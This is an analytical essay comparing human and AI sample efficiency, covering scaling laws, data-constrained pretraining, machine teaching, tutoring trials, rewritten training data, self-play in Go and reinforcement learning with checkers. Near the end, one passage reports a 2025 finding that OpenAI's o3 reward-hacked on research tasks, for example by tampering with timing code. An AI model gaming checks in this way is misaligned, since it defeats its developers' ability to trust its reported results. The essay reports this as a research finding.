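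This casts some doubt on a popular explanation of why people learn from so little data. The LessWrong post argues that the brain's apparent efficiency is partly due to its size. The brain has around 150 trillion synapses, perhaps 15 times the rumoured number of parameters in one of the largest frontier models. Evolution could add synapses, which use more energy, but it couldn't easily add years of experience, so it produced an enormous network that learns from little data. The post applies the same reasoning to self-driving cars. A Tesla's computer has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for about 32 billion parameters at four bits each, which is more than 3 OOMs below the number of synapses in the driver's brain. The car needs billions of miles of driving data to make up for its small network.

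Patel replies to this type of argument with the limit just derived, which he puts at a factor of about 10. He estimates that people are thousands to millions of times more sample-efficient than current models. Even at the bottom of that range, unlimited model size would explain only a small part of the gap. He concludes that humans are on a different scaling curve.

The Chinchilla law, which Patel relies on, fails in this region. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, trained networks of 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters on 100 to 400 million tokens, tuning the number of passes through the data each time. Under the Chinchilla law, quadrupling the data should lower the error by the same amount for every size of network, but in the experiments it helped larger networks more. This shows that large networks make better use of extra data, but it is little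 evidence about how they could do without it. The law that Xu and colleagues propose instead still has an error floor that depends on the amount of data, and the error cannot fall below it however many parameters the network has. Patel's conclusion holds for all three formulas, as long as the training method stays the same.

Byrnes has a different objection. In the discussion under the post, he accepts that the story about size is coherent but doesn't believe it, partly because cortical circuits look nothing like transformer layers. He asks for a learning algorithm that could spend the equivalent of 18 years exploring virtual worlds, watching videos and reading, and then learn to drive in 30 hours. The post's author gives a 60% chance that a much larger version of EfficientZero V2, an existing game-playing system, could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving.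 Even if the author is right, two years of driving is much more than 30 hours, though the system would start without the equivalent of a childhood's learning.

### Experiments with scarce data and ample computation

The scaling law assumes a single pass through the data and a standard way of training. Since computation is growing much faster than the supply of text, several groups have recently studied how much more a network can learn from a fixed amount of text with unlimited computation. These studies are the closest machine learning has come to testing the brain's situation.

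The simplest method is to repeat the data. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* summarises earlier work which found that up to four passes are almost as good as fresh text, and that the gains fade quickly after that. With too many passes or too many parameters, a network starts to overfit, which means it memorises accidental features of its training text and performs worse on new text.

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, tried to get past that point with 200 million tokens of web text. With ordinary settings, a network of 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one of 600 million. They then increased weight decay, which steadily pulls every parameter towards zero and discourages memorising. The best setting for their largest networks was over 30 times the usual one. With the increased weight decay, larger networks always did better, and the error approached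 a limit of 3.43, compared with 3.75 for the best ordinary network.

Combining several networks in an ensemble worked better still. Each network trains separately from a different random start, and their predictions count equally. An ensemble of three networks with 300 million parameters each beat the projected limit for a single network of any size. The projected error for an ensemble with unlimited members of unlimited size is 3.17.

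Kim and colleagues measure these improvements by how much more text the ordinary method would need to do as well. Stronger weight decay and unlimited network size are worth 2.29 times as much text, and adding ensembles raises this to 5.17 times. Both figures are extrapolations, and the best networks they trained reached 2.09 and 3.75. The gains stayed about the same up to 1.6 billion tokens, the largest amount tested, which is some evidence that the gains don't depend on data being so scarce.

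The same paper reports a much larger factor, 17.5, for further training in mathematics. Eight copies of a 3-billion-parameter model, each trained on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text, averaged 40.6% on three benchmarks. A single model trained on the full 73 billion tokens scored 39.2%, but it used the original training settings, whereas the eight copies used better ones. On the smaller dataset, better settings alone raised a single model's score from 30.6% to 35.8%, about half of the total improvement to 40.6%. The factor would probably be much smaller if both sides used equally good settings.

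Results from 2026 are of a similar size. Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) reports that an ensemble totalling 18 billion parameters, trained on 100 million tokens, matches a standard model trained on a billion, a factor of 10. Xu and colleagues estimate that hiding random words in the training text as an additional exercise, on top of strong weight decay, is worth 1.3 times as much data. In *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (2026), Baron, Berman and colleagues worked out how weight decay and the learning rate (the size of each correction to the parameters) should change with the size of the network, the amount of data and the number of passes. On 100 million tokens, the previous best method reached an error of 3.35 with 1e19 FLOP and got worse with more computation. Their method reached 3.27 with the same computation and went below 3.20 with 1e20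 FLOP. They confirm that larger networks overfit sooner, while extra ensemble members usually reduce overfitting.

If the gains from four passes over the data, unlimited model size, and regularisation (techniques such as weight decay that prevent overfitting) with ensembles all multiplied in full, models would need around 4 × 8 × 5, or 160, times less data. Even this generous estimate, which counts part of the benefit of size twice, falls short of the bottom of Patel's range. The gains came within about a year, and better methods could exceed 160. But simply adding parameters and computation to current methods doesn't come close to human sample efficiency.

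Achieving these gains also lowers training efficiency, which Forethought's multipliers measure. Under the 20-to-1 rule, training on 100 million tokens would take about 3e15 FLOP. Baron and colleagues used up to 1e20, over 30,000 times as much. Like the brain, their networks use a lot of computation on each data point because they have so few. If human sample efficiency came from size and heavy computation per data point, a learner designed to save computation would have to give up some of that sample efficiency.

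A smaller network can retain much of a large ensemble's improvement. Kim and colleagues had an ensemble of eight networks write new text, then trained a single network of 300 million parameters on that text and the original text. The single network kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement. A small computer in a car may therefore be less of an obstacle than the LessWrong post suggests, since the large network is mainly needed during training.

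### Gwern's proposal to train enormous networks differently

All of these limits assume something close to normal training. In *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, Gwern proposes changing it drastically. He suspects that the brain generalises well because it has far more connections than its data require and learns in a way that prevents it from memorising. He thinks current language models, by contrast, absorb vast amounts of text with comparatively few parameters, so they know far more than any person but make strange mistakes.

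Gwern proposes training networks with many trillions of parameters on small, varied and carefully filtered datasets, with very high learning rates. Normal training makes small corrections and settles into the nearest good solution, which may rely heavily on memorised detail. Very large corrections would keep throwing the network out of such solutions (the "catapulting" of the title) until it reached one broad enough to hold it. Gwern expects these broad solutions to generalise more as humans do. The network would perform badly for most of its training and improve only near the end. This might explain why nobody has discovered the method, because a developer who saw such a run would probably stop it early.

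The proposal is attractive because it would explain several things at once, such as why people forget so much and why children develop in sudden spurts. But this isn't evidence that the method works, and Gwern himself calls the proposal speculative. The experiments of Kim and colleagues support his case for very large networks, which became useful once weight decay was strong enough to stop them memorising. The experiments give less support to his case for extreme learning rates that repeatedly rise and fall. Kim and colleagues didn't try such rates, but the best learning rate they found was three times lower for the two larger networks than for the two smaller ones.

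All the published experiments here used far fewer parameters relative to their data than the brain does. The largest single network of Kim and colleagues had 7 parameters per token, and Q Labs' whole ensemble had 180, while the brain has about 100,000 synapses for each second of experience. Gwern asks how large a network can get before it stops becoming more sample-efficient, and whether better regularisation could raise that limit. Neither question can be settled from the existing results at ratios near the brain's. He suggests training a multi-trillion-parameter network for relatively few steps and testing it on arithmetic, small images and adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to fool a network. Training a 2-trillion-parameter network on a single pass over a billion tokens would take 1.2e22 FLOP, about an eighth of the computation used to train AlphaStar in 2019.

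## Better data, better teaching and a better order of lessons

Forethought lists two gains from better education, meaning education that teaches more per hour rather than lasting longer. It estimates a gain of at least 3 to 10 times from a larger share of relevant data, and 3 to 300 times from higher-quality data. Multiplied together, these give a gain of 9 to 3,000 times, or about 1 to 3.5 orders of magnitude (OOMs).

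### Hours of relevant study

The factor of 3 for relevance comes from Forethought, which divides the 24 hours in a day by 8 hours of focused study. The factor of 10 implies about 26,000 hours of relevant study by the age of 30, which is plausible. Someone who studies and works on technical subjects for 2,000 hours a year from the age of 18 reaches 24,000 hours by 30. Counting only the years from 22 onwards gives 16,000 hours and raises the factor to about 16.

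This treats all the other hours as worthless, which is too generous to the AI system. The brain consolidates memories during sleep, and a researcher who had read only machine learning papers would probably write badly and might also reason badly. Developers face the same problem when they choose training data. In Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), Tom Davidson expects AI companies to train their systems partly on AI research, but to spend a good part of the training on subjects that transfer well to it, such as mathematics and cybersecurity, and on general skills such as using a computer.

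In their earlier research note, Davidson and colleagues observed that people spend only a small fraction of their time on focused academic learning. An online commenter replied with a more basic objection. People spend at least a tenth of their first decade building a world model, meaning a general understanding of how things and people behave. The commenter argued that evolution has heavily optimised at least the first couple of those years, so better schooling would hardly change the total amount of learning a person needs.

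Davidson asked whether the commenter would then accept that learning from age five or six could be orders of magnitude more efficient. He also pointed out that the objection doesn't apply to the brain's shortage of data. The commenter agreed that learning around age ten is presumably far from optimal, but placed more of the valuable learning before age two than others in the discussion did. Another participant thought the most valuable years were 2 to 7 and 13 to 25, though nobody had a measurement to support their view.

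The objection matters less for upward gains, where a learner learns more from the same computation, than for downward gains, where it learns the same amount from less. Suppose that nothing can shorten the first two years of the 32 in the human lifetime anchor. Those years take a sixteenth of the computation, so even if better data made the other 30 years 3,000 times as efficient, the whole education would still take a little over a sixteenth of the original computation, a downward gain of about 16. If the learner instead uses the same computation as before, with two years on an ordinary childhood and 30 years on learning at 3,000 times the usual efficiency, it ends up with the equivalent of 90,000 years of study, an upward gain of about 2,800. Forethought counts upward gains, so the objection matters little unless a much more capable researcher also needs a much longer childhood.

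### Why a good teacher can save so much

Learning theory has a standard example of what a teacher can save. A cut-off lies somewhere on a line from 0 to 1, with every point below it white and every point above it black. A learner sees some points with their colours and has to locate the cut-off to within 0.001.

If the points arrive at random, the learner knows only that the cut-off lies between the highest white point and the lowest black one. With n random points, the gap between neighbours is about 1/n on average, so the learner needs about 1,000 of them. A learner that can choose its own points needs only ten. It asks for the colour of the middle point, which rules out half of the line, then asks about the middle of what remains, so ten questions shrink the range by a factor of 1,024. A teacher who knows the cut-off needs only two points, one white and one black, placed 0.001 apart on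 either side of it.

Zhu, Singla and colleagues (2018) point out in *An Overview of Machine Teaching* that a teacher can convey the cut-off to any degree of precision with two examples. To locate it to within a millionth without a teacher, a learner needs about a million random examples, or 20 that it chooses itself. Compared with random examples, teaching reduces the number needed 500-fold when the learner would need about 1,000, and 500,000-fold when it would need a million. Theory therefore gives no reason why the multiplier for data quality should stop at 300. But this example is about as favourable to teaching as an example can be, so it is not a reason to expect a multiplier of 300.

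The teacher reduces the number of examples the learner needs, but not the amount of information. Ten answers of "white" or "black" carry ten bits, enough to pick out one of 1,024 intervals. The teacher conveys the same information through the exact positions of two points, so the learner has to be able to distinguish those positions. In *Machine Teaching for Bayesian Learners in the Exponential Family*, Zhu (2013) models a learner that finds this difficult by adding a penalty of c/ε for telling apart two examples that are a distance ε apart. The teacher then has to minimise log(ε) + c/ε, which is smallest at ε = c. The harder it is for the learner to tell close examples apart, the further apart the teacher must place them, and the less precisely the learner ends up knowing the cut-off.

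The teacher also has to know how the learner learns. Zhu and colleagues give the example of a learner that estimates the slope of a line through the origin. If it only fits the data, one point on the line is enough. But many learners, such as networks with weight decay, pull their estimates towards zero to avoid overfitting, so the teacher has to exaggerate the slope to compensate. Suppose the true slope is 1 and the teacher assumes a pull of strength 1. The teacher should then give a single point at x = 1 and y = 2, twice as high as the true line. If the pull actually has strength 2, the learner will estimate a slope of 2/3.

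AI developers have an advantage over schoolteachers because they know exactly which learning algorithm their system uses and can try a lesson on one copy before giving it to another. But the learner may still make mistakes that its algorithm doesn't predict. Telle, Håvardstun and Hernandez-Orallo (2026), in *Teaching and Learning under Deductive Errors*, note that most theories of teaching assume that the learner reasons from its examples without error, which is untrue of people and of language models that learn from a few examples. When the learner makes such errors, a teacher can only aim for a high probability of an approximately correct result. The cut-off example has a similar weakness, since it assumes that every point has the right colour. For this error-free case, *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) restates the exponential saving from chosen questions.

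Some facts also take many examples to teach, even with a good teacher. Suppose a learner knows that at most one of 1,000 boxes contains a prize. If the prize is in box 612, the teacher only has to open that box. If there is no prize, the teacher has to open all 1,000 to show this. Zhu and colleagues report that the number of examples a teacher needs can be arbitrarily smaller or larger than the standard measure of how hard a subject is to learn from random examples. Finding the best set of examples can also be very hard computationally, even in simple cases.

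Language models already have some skill at teaching. In *Do Large Language Models Mentalize When They Teach?*, Harootonian, Ho and colleagues (2026) gave a range of models a teaching task that psychologists had used with people. For most models, the theory that best explained their choices was that they act like an ideal teacher, working out what the learner is missing and supplying it. Prompts that walked the models through this reasoning did not reliably improve their later teaching and sometimes made it worse.

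### What tutoring does for people

Education researchers measure the benefit of good teaching as an effect size, which is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation (how widely individual scores spread). The most famous figure comes from the psychologist Benjamin Bloom, who reported in *The 2 Sigma Problem* (1984) that students with a personal tutor scored two standard deviations higher than students in an ordinary class, enough to put the average tutored student above 98% of the class.

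Later research has not confirmed this. *The Relative Effectiveness of Human Tutoring, Intelligent Tutoring Systems, and Other Tutoring Systems* (VanLehn, 2011) found an average effect of 0.79 standard deviations for human tutors and 0.76 for computer tutors that responded to each step of a student's work. VanLehn attributed part of Bloom's result to a stricter standard for the tutored students, who had to score higher on each unit's test before moving on. *The Impressive Effects of Tutoring on PreK-12 Learning* (Nickow, Oreopoulos and Quan, 2020) pooled 96 randomised trials in schools and found an average effect of 0.37.

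An effect size measures how far students have moved relative to other students, so converting it into a multiplier on learning speed requires knowing how much they would have learned anyway. If a year of ordinary schooling raises scores by g standard deviations and a year of tutoring adds d, tutored students learned (g + d)/g times as much. Hill, Bloom and colleagues (2008), in *Empirical Benchmarks for Interpreting Effect Sizes in Research*, found that American children's reading scores rise by about 1.5 standard deviations between kindergarten and first grade, 0.4 between fourth and fifth grade, and 0.06 in the last year of high school. An effect of 0.37 would mean 1.2 times as much learning for the youngest children, 1.9 times for the ten-year-olds and 7 times for the oldest. The 7 mostly reflects how little a year of high school adds to scores on a general reading test. Many tutoring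 programmes also add hours of teaching, so even a correct ratio doesn't give the gain per hour.

Trials of AI tutors have produced very mixed results, largely because they compare the tutors with different things. *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (Kestin, Miller and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the few trials that allow a rough estimate of the multiplier. Students in a Harvard physics course took one lesson with an AI tutor carefully designed by their instructors, and another on a different topic in a well-run class. Their median gain from pre-test to post-test was more than twice as large with the tutor, with an effect size of roughly 0.7 to 1.3. They also spent less time on the tutored lesson, a median of 49 minutes compared with 60 in class, so the gain per minute was nearly 3 times as large. But the trial covered only two lessons and tested students straight afterwards.

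*From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone and colleagues, 2025) found an effect of 0.31 from a six-week after-school programme with a chatbot in Nigeria. The comparison students had no such programme, so the figure combines the effects of the chatbot and the extra lessons. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani and colleagues, 2025), high school students in Turkey practised mathematics with one of two versions of GPT-4 or without AI. Students with the ordinary chatbot did 48% better on the practice problems than students without AI, but 17% worse on a later exam taken without AI. Students with a version that gave hints and held back answers did 127% better in practice than students without AI, and about the same in the exam.

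The best of these results support a factor of 2 to 3, which is the bottom of Forethought's range for data quality. We can infer little from them about the top of the range, because an AI learner isn't limited by human reading speed or fatigue, and no trial has used a teacher much better than the best human teachers. But no result measured in people suggests a factor of 30, let alone 300.

### Selecting better text

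Experiments on language models measure the multiplier more directly. A developer trains one model on ordinary text and another on improved text, then compares how much computation each needed to reach the same score. Developers can improve the text by selecting from existing texts, rewriting them, or changing their order.

In *DataComp-LM* (2024), a major study of data selection, Li, Fang and colleagues collected 240 trillion tokens of web text and invited researchers to compete at filtering it. The most useful step was a small classifier that scores each page by its resemblance to examples of good text. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on 2.6 trillion tokens, mostly from the filtered pages, did about as well across 53 tasks as Meta's Llama 3 8B, with 6.6 times less training computation.

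Better data accounts for only part of the 6.6. Llama 3 8B learned from 15 trillion tokens, far more than the Chinchilla ratio recommends for its size, so much of its computation improved it little. By the scaling law, its extra size and data should lower the avoidable error by 15 to 19% if the two datasets are equally good. A developer who split the budget optimally could get the same reduction with 2.4 times the computation using the corrected constants, or 4 times using DeepMind's. The better data is therefore equivalent to about 2.4 to 4 times more computation. Llama 3's text was already filtered, though, so the gain over unfiltered web pages would be larger.

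Selection can also raise the share of relevant data. In *The FineWeb Datasets*, Penedo and colleagues (2024) had a language model rate web pages for educational value and kept the best. On a benchmark of exam questions, models trained on these pages matched models trained on other open web datasets with about a tenth of the tokens. This factor of 10 is the top of Forethought's range for relevance, but it was measured on a test that closely resembles the material the filter selected.

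These gains are hard to credit to Forethought's list, because the list starts from human learning. An educated person learns from material that teachers and publishers have already filtered, rather than from a random sample of the web. When a developer removes spam and keeps the textbooks, the model's material catches up in quality with a student's. That saving closes part of the gap between AI and the brain, so also counting it as a gain beyond the brain would count it twice.

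### Rewriting text

Rewriting is closer to Forethought's example of the outstanding communicator. A language model keeps the content roughly the same but presents it more clearly or in a more useful form. In *Rephrasing the Web*, Maini, Seto and colleagues (2024) had a model rewrite web pages in styles such as an encyclopedia article or a series of questions and answers. Training on a mixture of the originals and the rewritten versions was about 3 times as fast as training on the originals alone.

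More recent results are larger. DatologyAI, a company that sells data curation, reported in *BeyondWeb* (2025) that training on its rewritten data was up to 7.7 times as fast as training on ordinary web data, and 2.7 times as fast as on the best comparable synthetic dataset it tested. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang et al., 2025) found that, with a large training budget, a mixture of one third rephrased text and two thirds web text reached the same error 5 to 10 times as fast as web text alone. Rephrased text on its own was no faster than web text. Models seem to need the variety of the original text as well as the clarity of the rephrased text, which suggests that developers can't make training 100 times as fast by rewriting all their data repeatedly.

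Rewriting the training text also takes compute. If a model with 8 billion parameters reads one token for every token it writes, at two FLOP per parameter each time, each new token takes about 3.2e10 FLOP. Training a 7-billion-parameter model on that token takes 4.2e10, so rewriting adds about three quarters to the training compute if the developer uses the text only once. For a 400-billion-parameter model, it adds just over 1%. Rewriting therefore adds relatively little compute when a small model can do it for a large one, which works as long as the content already exists.

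### Changing the order

Human courses put easy material first, and some theory suggests that machines should benefit from this too. Zhu and colleagues cite a proof that one simple type of learner converges faster if it sees clear-cut examples before borderline ones. In practice the effect has been small. In *When Do Curricula Work?*, Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur (2021) trained thousands of image classifiers with examples ordered from easy to hard, from hard to easy, or at random. With a normal training budget and clean data, the order made almost no difference. Starting with easy examples did help when training time was short or many of the labels were wrong.

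A better order is somewhat more likely to help language models, because they usually see each text only once and may never return to a lesson that came too early. Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Random Sampling*, trained over 200 models and found that some orderings reached the performance of random order in 18 to 45% fewer steps, a factor of 1.2 to 1.8. *How Learning Rate Decay Wastes Your Best Data in Curriculum-Based LLM Pretraining* (Luo and colleagues, 2025) gives one reason why earlier attempts had disappointed. Developers normally lower the learning rate, which sets the size of the corrections to the network, towards the end of training, so the best text changes the network very little if it comes last. When Luo and colleagues lowered the learning rate more gently and averaged the last few versions of the network, putting the best text last raised benchmark scores by 1.64%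 compared with random order.

A factor of 2 from ordering is a generous estimate based on these results. People probably benefit more from a good order, which schooling already provides, because a student who can't follow a lecture learns almost nothing from it, while a network trained on algebra before arithmetic will still get plenty of arithmetic later.

### The human-quality ceiling

All these methods start from something that people have written. In his 2026 essay for Forethought, Davidson uses the term "human-quality ceiling" for the best data that developers can easily derive from human experts and human-made work. A good undergraduate's demonstration is below the ceiling, and a future superintelligence's would be above it.

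He argues that past improvements only brought data closer to this ceiling. Filtering removes text that is far below it, and rewriting produces more text close to it. Developers now also buy data very near the ceiling. OpenAI has reportedly paid over 100 former investment bankers about $150 an hour to build financial models for its systems to learn from, and the start-up Mechanize creates exercises in which AI has to rebuild complex real software. In each case, the developer extracts a skill that already exists in someone's head or in a finished product. Above the ceiling there is no existing skill to extract, so AI has to construct better data than any that exists.

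Good teaching helps much more with spreading knowledge than with creating it, as the cut-off example shows. A teacher needs only two examples because the teacher knows the answer. When nobody knows the answer yet, the best available method is to ask well-chosen questions, and it takes ten of them. Once an AI system has found the answer, it can teach its successors with two examples, but it had to make the discovery without a teacher.

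Davidson doesn't expect progress to stop at the ceiling. Setting a hard problem and checking the answer is often easier than solving it, and Forethought points to experts who already build exercises they couldn't complete themselves. Such exercises are the basis of reinforcement learning, in which AI generates its own experience. An AI system can also think about a task for a long time, and its successor can learn to produce the result directly.

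But thinking for longer uses more computation, and the supply of computation is fixed in a software intelligence explosion. Suppose a system generates k tokens of thought for every token it keeps as training data, and is the same size as the model it teaches. Each kept token takes 2k FLOP per parameter to produce and 6 to learn from. If the data is M times as good as ordinary data, the net gain is M × 3/(k + 3).

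| Tokens of thought per token kept | Net gain if the data is 3 times as good | 30 times as good | 300 times as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 | 23 | 225 |
| 10 | 0.7 | 7 | 69 |
| 100 | 0.09 | 0.9 | 9 |
| 1,000 | 0.009 | 0.09 | 0.9 |

If each token kept takes 1,000 tokens of thought, even data that is 300 times as good isn't worth making for a single use. Using the data ten times cuts the computation needed to make it to a tenth per use, and a good textbook can serve many later models. This computation could arguably be left out of the comparison with people, because the human lifetime anchor doesn't include the brains of a student's teachers or of the people who wrote the student's books. An AI company would still have to supply it. Forethought acknowledged in the 2025 paper that making high-quality data may take significant computation that developers did not need before, but it did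 not reduce the multiplier for data quality.

Davidson's main claim is that passing the ceiling slows progress once but doesn't stop it from accelerating. Suppose that, with plenty of human data, AI would take 4 months to go from human level to somewhat above it, and 1 month from there to superintelligence. Without that data, the steps might take 6 months and 1.5 months. Each step takes 50% longer, but the second is still four times as fast as the first. AI lacks human data in both steps, so this gives no reason to expect a larger slowdown in the second. Including a separate delay from the lack of human writing about newly invented techniques, he would be surprised if the explosion took more than twice as long.

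The argument works if the handicap is the same at every step, but it might grow, since checking an answer could get harder as the problems move further beyond anything people understand. In the example, the handicap would have to quadruple between the two steps to cancel the acceleration, but the example assumes much faster acceleration than Forethought's median estimates. With r at 1.2 and the median value for the returns to parallel research, the pace of progress rises by only about 3.5% each time software doubles, or 12% per OOM, so progress would stop accelerating if the handicap grew by more than that. At an r of 2.5, which Forethought considers typical of the cases where progress accelerates at all, the handicap could grow by about 50% per OOM before acceleration stopped.

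The loss of human data could also lower r. Forethought estimates r from how fast software has improved in the past, and Davidson thinks a large fraction of that improvement may have come from better data. In the same essay, he concludes that if algorithms would have improved only half as fast without growing computation, the estimate of r would halve. The same reasoning should apply to data. If more than a sixth of past progress came from extracting human expertise, and constructed data replaced none of it, an r of 1.2 would fall below 1. This is a worst case, since constructed data will surely replace some of the loss. But Davidson's conclusion still depends on how productive data construction turns out to be, and he has no estimate of that.

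Davidson also considers a model in which the ceiling has the opposite effect. If data gets steadily harder to improve as it approaches the ceiling, past progress already includes a growing drag. The drag would stop growing above the ceiling, so progress would accelerate more than forecasts based on the past suggest. Davidson prefers the model with a single slowdown because extracting data and constructing it seem to him like different activities. He also notes that data in many areas is already close to the ceiling, and that if progress there hasn't slowed, which he finds plausible, the effect is probably small. Those areas are the right place to look for evidence, but growing computation could have hidden a slowdown that would appear once the supply of chips was fixed.

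## Experience that AI generates for itself

Once AI passes the human-quality ceiling, it has to make its own training data. It can learn from its own attempts if there is a way to identify the good ones. In self-play, it plays games against itself, and the rules determine which side won. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program scores its attempts, such as by checking a mathematical answer or running tests on code.

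### How self-play works

AlphaZero is a DeepMind program that learned chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go from the rules alone. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe its training. A neural network looks at a position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. It starts with random parameters, and training repeats four steps:

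1. The program plays a game against itself. Before each move it simulates 800 continuations, guided by the network, and favours the moves it explored most.
2. The rules determine the result.
3. Training adjusts the network so that its estimates move towards the actual result and its move probabilities move towards the choices made by the search.
4. The adjusted network plays both sides of the next games.

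Looking ahead usually finds a better move than the network's first guess, so the network always has slightly better play to learn from. Its opponent improves at the same pace, so the games remain useful for training.

All this requires an exact simulator that takes little compute to run. AlphaZero knows the rules of its games perfectly, and at 200 moves a game it examines about 160,000 positions for each game it finishes. Nobody can try out a business decision or a drug that many times.

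The network also learns only a narrow skill. DeepMind trained a separate network for each game. *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that a network trained on chess can't play Go well, though the same algorithm learns both. Forethought considers this distinction important for a software intelligence explosion because AI researchers would be looking for better learning algorithms, which tend to transfer between subjects much better than trained networks do.

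Even within one game, self-play teaches a network only about the kinds of positions that self-play reaches. KataGo, a superhuman Go program that learned by self-play, can lose to opponents that play badly by normal standards. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), researchers trained programs specifically to exploit KataGo, and these won over 97% of their games against it when it ran at superhuman settings. People later learned to beat KataGo with the same strategy.

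### A comparison in Go

Suppose a Go professional has practised for 10,000 hours. At 1e15 FLOP per second, the brain performs 3.6e22 FLOP in that time. If all of that practice were hour-long games, the player would have played 10,000 games.

According to Our World in Data, the computation used in a training run can be estimated either from the hardware and how long it ran or by counting the operations the network performs. For AlphaZero, the two methods give nearly the same result. A network of the size it used for Go has about 24 million parameters in its main layers and applies each one at all 361 points of the board, which takes 1.7e10 FLOP per position. Its 21 million games, with 200 moves each and 800 simulations per move, therefore took about 5.7e22 FLOP. The 5,000 chips that generated the games could perform at most 5.6e22 operations in the 34 hours of training, so 5e22 is a reasonable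 estimate.

AlphaGo Zero, its predecessor, played 29 million games in its longest run, with a network twice as deep and 1,600 simulations per move. The same method of counting gives 3e23 FLOP. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) cites an analysis in which GPT-3 took 1.5 times as much computation as AlphaGo Zero, which implies about 2e23 FLOP for AlphaGo Zero.

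KataGo took much less compute to train. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, trained it for 19 days on about 27 graphics chips. The chips could have performed at most 5.5e21 FLOP in that time, or about 2e21 at a third of their peak speed.

| Learner | Games | FLOP | Games, relative to the person | FLOP, relative to the person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person, 10,000 hours | 10,000 | 3.6e22 | 1 | 1 |
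| AlphaGo Zero, 40 days | 29 million | 2e23 to 3e23 | 2,900 | 6 to 8 |
| AlphaZero, 34 hours | 21 million | 5e22 | 2,100 | 1.4 |
| AlphaZero, first 8 hours | 5 million | 1.2e22 | 500 | 0.3 |
| KataGo, 19 days | 4.2 million | 2e21 | 420 | 0.06 |

Every AI system needed hundreds to thousands of times as many games as a human. AlphaGo Zero also used more computation than the human brain, while AlphaZero used about the same amount and KataGo used nearly 20 times less. The AlphaZero figures could be off by a factor of 2, since Wu attributes 41 chip-years to its main Go run, but 34 hours on 5,000 chips is only 19 chip-years.

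The full runs also produced players much stronger than any person, so they overstate the computation needed to match one. After 8 hours, AlphaZero had used a third of the professional's computation and was better than the version of AlphaGo that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Wu also ran two-day versions of KataGo's training, which reached roughly professional strength. His count of positions examined implies about 4e19 FLOP, about 850 times less than the professional's computation. Even if the chips had run at peak speed for the full two days, they would have used 60 times less.

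This is the trade the scaling law suggests for an undertrained brain, with a far smaller network learning from far more experience. In Go it saves about 2 to 3 OOMs. The saving would be smaller in a broader subject, because the 3.6e22 FLOP includes the Go player's circuits for walking, talking and recognising faces. KataGo, however, started from random play, without the teachers and centuries of recorded games that the professional learned from.

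The differences between the programs also show how fast efficiency can improve on a task with a perfect checker. ELF OpenGo, Facebook's replication of AlphaZero, used 74 chip-years and beat four leading professionals in all 20 of their games. KataGo surpassed it with 1.4 chip-years. Some of the methods may work less well on other tasks. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) points out that Go and chess may require dividing computation differently between finishing more games and searching more positions.

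### Imagined experience

All these programs could play an unlimited number of games. *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (Ye and colleagues, 2021) introduced EfficientZero, a program from researchers at Tsinghua University and Berkeley that had only two hours of play in each of 26 Atari video games. That is about as long as the human testers had practised, and EfficientZero's median score was slightly better than theirs. An earlier program, DQN, needed 500 times as much play to do about as well.

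EfficientZero isn't given the rules of the game, so it learns a model that predicts how the game will respond to each move and what reward will follow. It then searches with this model, as AlphaZero searches with the real rules. As the model improves, EfficientZero uses it to search again from earlier moments of play, so it keeps learning from the same two hours of experience.

This uses a lot of computation. Two hours of play contain 100,000 moves. With the published settings, training draws about 31 million samples from those moves. Each sample covers six consecutive moments, and training runs 50 simulations at nearly every one of them. That makes about 9 billion imagined moves, or about 90,000 for each real one.

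The approach is attractive where real experience is hard to get and computation is plentiful. Forethought lists EfficientZero as one way AI could learn real jobs from little real data. In a software intelligence explosion, though, computation is the scarce resource. Imagined experience is also only as good as the model that generates it, and learning how a company works would take more than the two hours of real experience that are enough for *Breakout*.

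These results date from 2017 to 2021. Researchers have since applied the same ideas to language models, usually with no opponent and with a checker providing the score.

### Learning from a checker

In the usual form of RLVR, a language model makes many attempts at the same problem, and a program gives each attempt a 1 if the final answer is right and a 0 if it is wrong. Training then makes every step of the above-average attempts more likely and every step of the below-average ones less likely. If all the attempts succeed or all fail, none is above or below average, so the model learns nothing from that problem.

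The best-known demonstration is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The Chinese company DeepSeek took a model already trained on ordinary text and trained it further on problems with checkable answers, without showing it any worked solutions. The model's score on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71%. This further training took about 100,000 chip-hours, under 4% of the chip-hours used to train the original model.

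Dwarkesh Patel stresses in *The data black hole at the center of AI* that the starting model has to succeed sometimes to learn from its own attempts. He adds that a student might try a textbook problem once or twice, while a model makes hundreds to thousands of attempts at each task. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, a batch of 64 attempts has a 6% chance of containing a success. Companies still pay human experts for demonstrations because these raise the success rate enough for learning to start.

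A checker also has to be hard to fool, because training a model on scores it got by cheating would teach it to cheat. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that OpenAI's o3 cheated in about 30% of its attempts at one set of AI research tasks. In some attempts, for example, it tampered with the code that timed its programs.

### New abilities or sharper old ones

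Researchers disagree about whether RLVR teaches models anything new. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after RLVR by the share of problems they solved at least once in k attempts. The trained models did better with a single attempt, but the original models caught up and then overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. Yue and colleagues concluded that RLVR mostly makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce.

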